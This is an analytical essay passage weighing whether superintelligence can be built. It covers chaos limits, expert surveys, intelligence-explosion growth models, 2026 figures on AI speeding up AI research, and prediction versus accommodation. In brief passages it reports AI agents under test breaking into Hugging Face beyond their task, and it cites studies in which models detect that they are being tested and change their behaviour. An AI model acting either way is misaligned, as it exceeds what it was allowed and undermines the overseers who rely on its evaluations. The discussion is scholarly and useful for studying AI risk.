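Line 1 now looks like the weakest. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably dismiss Go programs, because Go has fixed rules and a closed board. But they also wrote, in a passage Rapaport quotes, that it was impossible "to even begin to collect" the data for a network that could respond appropriately in any given conversation. Chatbots in 2026 do this in most of their conversations, although nobody built them by modelling a brain. They still make mistakes, but if "any" conversation means that mistakes are not allowed, people can't do it either.

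### A world that is hard to predict

Intelligence might keep growing but bring less and less benefit. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds progress back. He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age, because that takes experiments, and the experiments have to wait for the cells to age. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. They could run simulations, but a simulation is faster than the real process only because it leaves something out, and someone has to check that the omission didn't matter.

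The mathematics of chaos gives some support to this objection. Suppose that a forecaster's initial error is e, that it doubles every d days, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches E. She can then see ahead for

T = d × log₂(E/e) days.

If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely gives her about twenty more days, and each further twenty days requires another factor of a thousand. According to Kelly, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist about AI, told him that intelligence is similar, with each additional level taking exponentially more computation and complexity.

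This matters less in fields such as mathematics and programming, where work seldom has to wait for slow physical processes like cell division. Chaos limits people's forecasts too, and Bostrom's definition requires only that the machine do much better than people. An agent that can correct its course also doesn't need to forecast as far ahead as one that has to get everything right at the start. Simon points to NASA's DART mission, which flew a spacecraft into an asteroid, as a sign that people who want a good enough approximation can often find one.

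A superintelligence could exist even if intelligence has diminishing returns, but it would be less able to turn thought into new medicines or weapons quickly. This weakens the premise that it could overpower humanity more than the premise that it can be built, though slow experiments could also delay building it.

### A sceptic in 2026

The computer scientist Cal Newport is more cautious than Landgrebe and Smith. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible or how to make it, and that if it can be made, many key innovations are still missing. He thinks that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough, and that the hope that they will design their own successors is an old futurist trope.

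This objection mostly challenges the claim that such AI is "attainable soon". Nobody has to understand intelligence to produce it, since it evolved without anyone understanding it. Newport himself stresses that AI is more than language models, and that the systems that drive cars and study proteins owe little to them. If so, the feasibility premise could still be true even if language models turn out to be a dead end.

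One reader of his post objects that AI is advancing too fast for such confidence, and cites ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The reader says the best models scored no more than 2% on it early in 2026 and had solved it completely by September. Another reader replies that such tests measure self-contained knowledge, not raw intelligence.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only a machine that does far better than we do, not one that never errs and never needs help. A third reader assumes the stricter standard in arguing that superintelligence is impossible because, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided.

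Newport also discusses a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blames reckless experiments with a fairly common technology. He may be right about the recklessness, but the attack also suggests that AI can act effectively in a messy environment that nobody modelled for it in advance, which is some evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's view. The attack isn't evidence of superintelligence, since hacking is only one domain.

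### What experts expect

Surveys of experts mostly ask when AI will reach roughly human level, so they don't directly measure how many experts accept the feasibility premise. The answers also depend a good deal on the definition of "human level".

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results of a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, so the 69-year difference suggests that nobody should rely heavily on either date.

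The survey covers AI at or somewhat above human level, not superintelligence. A respondent could be certain that machines will do every job slightly better than people and still doubt that they will ever be far better. The questions are also about what will happen rather than what is possible, so an expert who expects a war or a lasting ban might give a low probability without doubting the feasibility premise.

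## Does the feasibility premise depend on an intelligence explosion?

Most expert forecasts stop at roughly human level, which leaves open how AI would get from there to superintelligence. The best-known answer is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates as a result. If no explosion can happen, the most famous argument for the feasibility premise fails, but the premise may still hold without it.

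### From Good to Bostrom

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'," he wrote. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes this passage in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) before arguing against the idea.

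Good's argument can't show that anyone could build the first superintelligence, because the machine he starts with already comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition of one. He assumes something like the feasibility premise and draws a conclusion about what would happen after the machine was built.

Later writers argued that the explosion could start from a lower level of AI. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI of about human level could set it off. He relied on a proportionality thesis, which holds that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold after seventy-three generations, though the thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes.

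As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have done what he did, so intelligence differs from the ability to design intelligent machines.

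In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced the thesis with a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort one more unit of intelligence requires. An AI that works on improving itself adds to the optimisation power as it gets smarter. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves.

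### One number decides the shape

Write I for intelligence, and suppose that optimisation power is proportional to I^a and recalcitrance to I^b. Bostrom's formula then becomes

dI/dt = k·I^p, where p = a − b

and k is a constant. The time it takes to double I is proportional to I^(1−p), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The last column below assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

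| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 2 years |

When p is above 1, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into a finite time. For p = 1.5, that time is about 3.4 times the length of the first doubling. The formula must fail at some point, because nothing real becomes infinite. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. But an explosion in AI doesn't have to go on forever, since ten doublings would probably be enough.

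The dispute is mostly about p. In Bostrom's most dramatic model, optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it, so a is 1, b is −1 and p is 2. According to Thorstad, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. If recalcitrance stays constant instead, p is 1 and growth is exponential. Exponential growth can be slow (at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years), though some writers would still call it an explosion.

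However, p depends on how we measure intelligence. If a test score rises by ten points every year, the score grows with p = 0, but a quantity that doubles with every ten points grows with p = 1. Intelligence has no natural unit, so neither scale is correct. It is more useful to ask whether the work needed for the next doubling of AI's research ability grows faster than that ability does. If it does, p is below 1 and progress slows, whereas p is above 1 if the ability grows faster.

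### Is research getting harder too quickly?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that its intelligence would then grow explosively. He considers explosive growth an extraordinary claim, so he thinks its defenders need equally strong evidence that growth would stay fast through many rounds of improvement.

One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Engineers kept doubling the capacity of computer chips every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 their research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and the industry made up the difference with more people and money. Thorstad thinks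 AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty comes from the problem, whoever works on it.

Bostrom had used the history of chips to support the opposite conclusion. He supposed capacity had doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean recalcitrance had fallen in inverse proportion to capacity. Thorstad is right that the effort wasn't constant. But his eighteen-fold figure measures the effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance is the effort per unit of added capacity. Capacity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years. If the effort per doubling rose only eighteen-fold, the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. So if the designers' own ability had grown in step with the chips, p would have been about 1.8, not far from Bostrom's 2.

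Ability does not grow in proportion to transistor counts, and Thorstad's case is stronger here. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The chess and Go results are less damaging to the explosion hypothesis than they look, because they are measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Defenders of the hypothesis still have to explain which scale matters for designing AI, and why.

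Thorstad's other main worry is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. New chip factories cost billions, transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and mines and power stations take time to build. But speeding up 99% of the process makes the limit a hundredfold, so each further step of automation raises the limit by more than the last. Even the tenfold limit would allow ten years of progress in one.

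AI might avoid the slowest steps by improving software on existing chips. But AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, which need computing power. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, cites an estimate that if all the world's most brilliant people worked at one AI company but had a hundredth of its current computing power, there would probably be less progress than there is today.

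### Benthall on prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, and writes the model as

dI/dt = (αI + β) / (γI + δ)

The AI contributes αI of the effort and outside researchers contribute β. The denominator is recalcitrance. As I increases, the rate of improvement approaches α/γ, so growth becomes linear, as in the p = 0 row of the table.

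To show that recalcitrance might really behave like this, Benthall considers prediction, a skill that hacking and persuasion both depend on. He models an ideal predictor with Bayes's rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H)·P(H)/P(D), which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. A predictor can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with a better prior P(H), or getting better data. But accuracy can't improve once the calculation is exact, and hardware limits speed. The predictor has no intelligent way to choose a better prior, since the prior is whatever it believes before it learns anything. Better data has to come from the outside world. Benthall infers that a program can't improve much just by rewriting itself.

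This shows that limits exist, but not that they are close. Exact Bayesian calculation is impractical for most realistic problems, so real systems approximate, and they may be able to approximate much better than they do now. The argument also applies best to a program cut off from the outside world. An AI that works at a company can run experiments, collect data and use new chips, and it can give any successor it designs a different prior. Benthall accepts that the cost of hardware and data depends on the environment, and doesn't regard his argument as decisive.

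A large acceleration may not require self-improvement. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the research, but once AI's contribution rivals that of humans, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's rate. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. People could fund this growth themselves, so the argument would work even if p were below 1, as long as the funding continued.

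### AI research by AI, 2025 to 2026

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, looked for signs of an explosion and found none. On 30 November 2025 he wrote that nobody had observed any of three things the risk argument requires: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or intractable lethal misalignment. Experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and humans had devised every major new architecture. He also noted that spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. (This comparison is weak, since scores on MMLU can't exceed 100% and the gains have to shrink as models approach it.)

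AI companies have since reported a big change in how they work. Pistillo and colleagues collect the companies' own figures. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic also says Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company was merging by November. OpenAI says its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday. These figures don't measure progress, because a company could produce ten times as much code without getting ten times as many good ideas. People also still set the overall direction of research at both companies.

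In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under twofold, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure might plausibly exceed twofold. The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

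The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate comes mainly from an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

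Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic says the details could help other developers speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". The finding is more credible than the company's word alone, but less credible than a result other researchers could reproduce.

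In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People may be poor judges of their own productivity, but if the ratings are even roughly right, most of the extra work isn't turning into faster progress. A reader commenting on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR explains how this can happen. If a programmer spent half her time on necessary work other than coding, even instantaneous coding can only double her output. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

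Even if METR's estimate is right, we can't infer from it whether p is above 1. Progress should speed up when AI first becomes good enough to help, just as it would if a company suddenly hired a thousand researchers. Thorstad and Bostrom could both expect that, but they disagree about whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards, through many more doublings and without a growing supply of money and chips from outside. One year of acceleration is too little evidence to show whether it would.

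A twofold acceleration is also well short of what people usually mean by an explosion. Pistillo and colleagues quote a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy, which defines an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. This definition doesn't require p to be above 1, since even growth that is gradually slowing could be that fast for a while.

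A year later, El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But El Louadi also claimed that progress shows no sign of accelerating because of AI, and that no longer holds up well. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress had begun to speed up about a month before he wrote, though probably in part for reasons other than AI.

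His claim about strategic awareness is also harder to defend, because Pistillo and colleagues cite studies in which models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Nobody has observed lethal misalignment, and it isn't clear how anyone could observe that it was intractable before it was too late.

### What the forecasters did with it

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times since. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

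Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, they calculated that AI was now speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given only a 50% chance that such a system would arrive before 2029.

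This forecast depends so heavily on METR's estimate that it isn't independent evidence of an explosion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi takes the danger just as seriously but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the whole approach exaggerates. He uses OpenAI and Google data on real work inside the companies, which is messier than benchmark tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. This evidence also comes from the companies themselves, but it is compatible with METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks. If Naam is right, the messy part of research could be the bottleneck that keeps p low.

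### Getting there slowly

Even if Thorstad is right and p is well below 1, intelligence in the growth model still increases without limit. With p = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes a year, a thousandfold increase takes 75 years, which is long by the standards of this debate but historically short. Growth would stop only if intelligence reached a ceiling or the effort to increase it ended. People can also build machines that surpass them without any help from AI. For example, AlphaGo plays Go better than the programmers who made it.

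The effort might well end if each doubling needs more researchers, chips and electricity than the last, until nobody will pay for it. This is the most serious way the lack of an intelligence explosion could threaten the claim that superintelligence can be built. It would happen only if costs rose steeply and AI did little to contain them. But AI can make research much cheaper without causing an explosion. The chip industry kept its doublings going for more than four decades with only human researchers, even though their productivity fell eighteen-fold.

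Slow, largely human-driven progress could therefore also reach superintelligence, though nobody can guarantee that it would. The intelligence explosion is an assumption about speed. It matters a great deal to the claim that superintelligence is attainable soon, less to the claim that it is attainable at all, and not at all to the claim that it is possible in principle. Proponents can treat the explosion as part of what Lakatos called the protective belt, and drop it while keeping the feasibility premise. Carlsmith's argument never assumed an explosion, and Pistillo and colleagues say that the dangers they describe do not depend on one.

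Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't rely on an intelligence explosion but thinks their proponents have more to prove. Slower progress gives rivals and governments time to react, so it is harder to show that AI would end up in control. Slower progress also weakens the case for acting now. If superintelligence is many decades away, safety research on today's systems may not apply to the systems that matter, and later generations will know more about the problem and have more money to spend on it.

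## Did language models confirm the feasibility premise, or was it adjusted to fit them?

Proponents of the feasibility premise have also changed their minds about how people will reach advanced AI. In 2008 hardly any of them expected the first broadly capable systems to be language models, programs that learn by predicting the next word in a text. Many now cite language models as strong evidence that superintelligence is attainable. If they would have said the same about any other kind of progress, it isn't clear how much this evidence supports the premise.

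### When does a prediction count for more?

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether facts a theory predicted support it more than facts it was built to fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought a theory couldn't predict a surprising result by luck, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar".

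Lakatos sided with prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted a prediction as novel only if neither a competing programme nor conventional wisdom predicted the same thing. But if novelty also requires that nobody knew the fact beforehand, Einstein gets no credit for explaining the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed asking instead whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. By Zahar's account, Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit, so it supports his theory even though the drift was already known.

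The philosopher John Worrall based the test on the theory instead of the theorist's thinking. He asks whether a fact follows from the theory's central idea with only natural assumptions, or whether someone had to tailor an assumption to fit the fact. For example, the planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. If the earth is also a planet, we would expect to see this whenever it overtakes another one. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre had to add extra circles to the planets' paths to explain it.

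Worrall also explains what evidence can support when a theory is adjusted to fit it. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists measure it from the pattern the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern then supports the claim that sodium light has that wavelength, but only for someone who already has other reasons to believe that light is a wave. Similarly, the feasibility premise doesn't specify how superintelligence would be built. Someone who concludes from language models that scaling them is the way to build it still needs other evidence that it can be built.

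Data can still be good evidence for a hypothesis that was built to fit them. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white tickets. If we draw a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and 30% are black, we can infer that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, and the draws strongly support that hypothesis even though we got it from them.

Bayes's rule shows what the two sides can agree on. For a piece of evidence E,

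odds after E = odds before E × P(E if superintelligence is attainable) / P(E if it is not).

Suppose someone starts with even odds that superintelligence is attainable. If she thinks language models had a 60% chance of succeeding if it is attainable and a 20% chance if it is not, their success raises her odds to 3 to 1. If she thinks the chance was 60% either way, her odds don't change, however impressive the models are.

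The date when someone proposed the premise doesn't appear in the rule. Dates still matter, because people who know that language models succeeded can easily persuade themselves that their view gave this a probability of 0.6 all along. What they wrote beforehand is a check on that. Dates also help us judge whom to trust about the future. Patrick Maher imagines one person who correctly predicts ninety-nine coin tosses and another who watches them and recites the results. We would trust only the first person about the hundredth toss, because she probably has a method.

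### The record before 2020

People who say that language models confirmed the forecasts often run together three claims:

- AI would become general, with one system able to do many kinds of intellectual work.
- It would do so by scaling neural networks, which means training larger networks of simple connected units on more data with more computing power.
- It would do so abruptly.

Most well-known writers on AI risk accepted the claim about generality, and some gave dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that the mean of his forecast for human-level AI was 2028. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt rather than programmed. No single system did all this by the end of 2019, but DeepMind's Gato combined most of it in 2022, so Legg was roughly right about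 the kind of system but expected it a few years too soon.

Forecasts about the route to superintelligence were much worse. In *Failure by Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that neural networks' resemblance to the brain was no reason to expect them to do what brains do. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him that year, praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expected people to copy human brains into computers before they could write equally capable software. Bostrom's 2014 book described several routes, including AI, brain emulation and biological enhancement.

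Christiano came much closer. In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016) he wrote that a large neural network might plausibly replicate fast human thinking, and that adding simple mechanisms such as memory and attention might make it human-level. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the technology company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They found that in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, error fell with the amount of training data n roughly as

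error ∝ n^(−b)

where b is a constant that depends on the task. If b is 0.1, for example, ten times as much data removes about a fifth of the error. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

Sceptics of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, instead expected it to fall short on its own. François Chollet, who later co-founded the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, wrote in 2017 that more layers and more data would relieve its limitations only superficially. Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), listed ten problems with it and thought it might be approaching a wall. Neither thought general AI was impossible. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with other techniques, and the best systems of 2026 do run code,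 search the web and use other software, so he could claim to have been partly right. But those systems still rely mainly on neural networks, which have improved far beyond the point where he thought progress might stall.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Hanson and Christiano about the pace of AI progress. He wrote in 2008 that at some point an AI would probably get far ahead of everything else in weeks or hours. Hanson expected gradual progress spread across many organisations. Christiano, in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

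Progress so far looks more like what Hanson and Christiano described. New models have usually been somewhat better than their predecessors, and several companies have stayed fairly close together. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose forecast was about a stage that AI may not have reached. It doesn't confirm Christiano's forecast either, because world output is still growing at a few per cent a year.

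In October 2017 Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo Zero, which had learnt Go from scratch in days. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen its predecessor, AlphaGo, and had lost money betting against how fast it would improve. He said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's views than his own were. That is a fair point about the direction of his error, but he was also fitting his view to the result afterwards, since he had bet on the opposite outcome.

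### Whose theory did language models confirm?

The feasibility premise didn't change, because it never specified how superintelligence would be built. Its defenders changed the supporting assumptions around it, which Lakatos called the "protective belt". They replaced the assumption that superintelligence would come from a breakthrough in understanding intelligence with the assumption that it would come from scaling neural networks. Yudkowsky made this change after the fact. Christiano and the Baidu researchers had described the scaling route before anyone had built a language model that could hold a conversation, and prominent rivals disagreed with them, so their prediction was novel by Lakatos's standard.

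Picking out Legg's and Christiano's forecasts in hindsight proves less than it seems to, because many people have made forecasts about AI and some were bound to look good by 2026. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a study that compared so many experiences in infancy with so many later personality traits that some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. The Baidu result is less open to this objection because it was a measured regularity that later researchers could extend.

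The revised theory also led to new predictions. In 2021 Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of a world with ever larger language models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject most of his outlook, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate". They add that he got the direction of its social effects mostly wrong, and that he has conceded this. In Lakatos's terms, the switch to scaling was progressive with respect to the technology.

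Some sceptics have also had to adjust their views to fit language models. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test in which a machine reads sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what is too big. The test seemed to require common sense. By 2019 systems built on language models were scoring above 90%, and many researchers decided, perhaps rightly, that the test was easier to pass without common sense than they had thought, though few of them had said so before the systems passed.

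### What the systems of 2026 can do

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5% in July 2025, on the original 50 problems | 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) | 0.5% in March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026, under standard conditions |
| METR's 50% time horizon (mostly software tasks) | About 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023 | At least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026 |

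The two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, revised it in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of all its problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the 43 hardest problems and later solved the last one, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Errors in the old problems may have lowered scores, but they can't plausibly explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

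The ARC-AGI-3 result depends on the harness, the software that passes the puzzle to the model and manages what the model remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness used to compare developers, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. People who say that AI has completely solved the test are quoting the second figure. People can solve every puzzle in the test, so Astra was still well short of them with the standard harness.

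A time horizon is a measure of how difficult a task AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation times human experts on each task and then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the human time. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, β controls how quickly success falls off, and h is the 50% horizon. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, and it is often several times faster than a person. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By May the best model had outgrown the test, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

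Other people's checks support the trend more than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, so some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked.

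AI ability is also very uneven. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI systems do worse on messy tasks, and they also do worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

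In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, which adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to its title, AI's research-related abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, as in mathematics and coding, but can't easily do so when success is vague or takes years to become clear.

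### Human level and far beyond it

These results are strong evidence that machines can match skilled people at a wide range of difficult intellectual work. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, partly because of what the tests can measure. Solving a problem with a known answer can't show that a machine is far better than everyone who might have written the problem. Time horizons have a similar limit. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about two and a half years, but one skilled person could still do that work in a year.

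Splitting the case where superintelligence is unattainable into two possibilities shows how much this matters. The starting probabilities and likelihoods below are only illustrative.

| Possibility | Before | Probability of the 2026 results | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is attainable | 50% | 0.6 | 65% |
| AI can't get near human level | 25% | 0.05 | 3% |
| AI can reach human level but not go far beyond it | 25% | 0.6 | 32% |

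The results nearly rule out the second possibility but don't change the relative odds of the other two. Even if they had ruled it out, the probability that superintelligence is attainable would have risen only to 67%. Someone who never took the second possibility seriously should hardly have changed her estimate.

The results may also be slight evidence that AI can go far beyond human level. If it couldn't, we might expect progress to slow as AI approached that level, particularly in systems that learn by imitating people. Progress in mathematics and programming has not obviously slowed in this way. Changing the last likelihood from 0.6 to 0.4 would raise the probability of superintelligence to 73%. But in these fields a computer can check the answers, so a system can learn from its own attempts without needing to imitate people. In work that depends on judgement, AI has not yet caught up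 with people, so we can't yet see what happens after it does. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to be far better than people at much of this work too.

### Did the rival view predict the same facts?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known alternative to the superintelligence outlook. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control of them. They expect slow change because a new ability has little effect until companies turn it into products, workers learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. In their guide to the essay, they say they would still expect slow change if AI's abilities kept advancing rapidly. They were puzzled when readers disappointed by GPT-5 adopted their view, and they think a breakthrough shouldn't lead anyone to abandon it.

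If they are right about what their view implies, high benchmark scores are about equally likely on either outlook, so by Bayes's rule the scores can't favour either. Neither side can claim to have predicted language models, since the essay appeared in April 2025. To compare the two outlooks, we need evidence from after that date on questions where they disagree.

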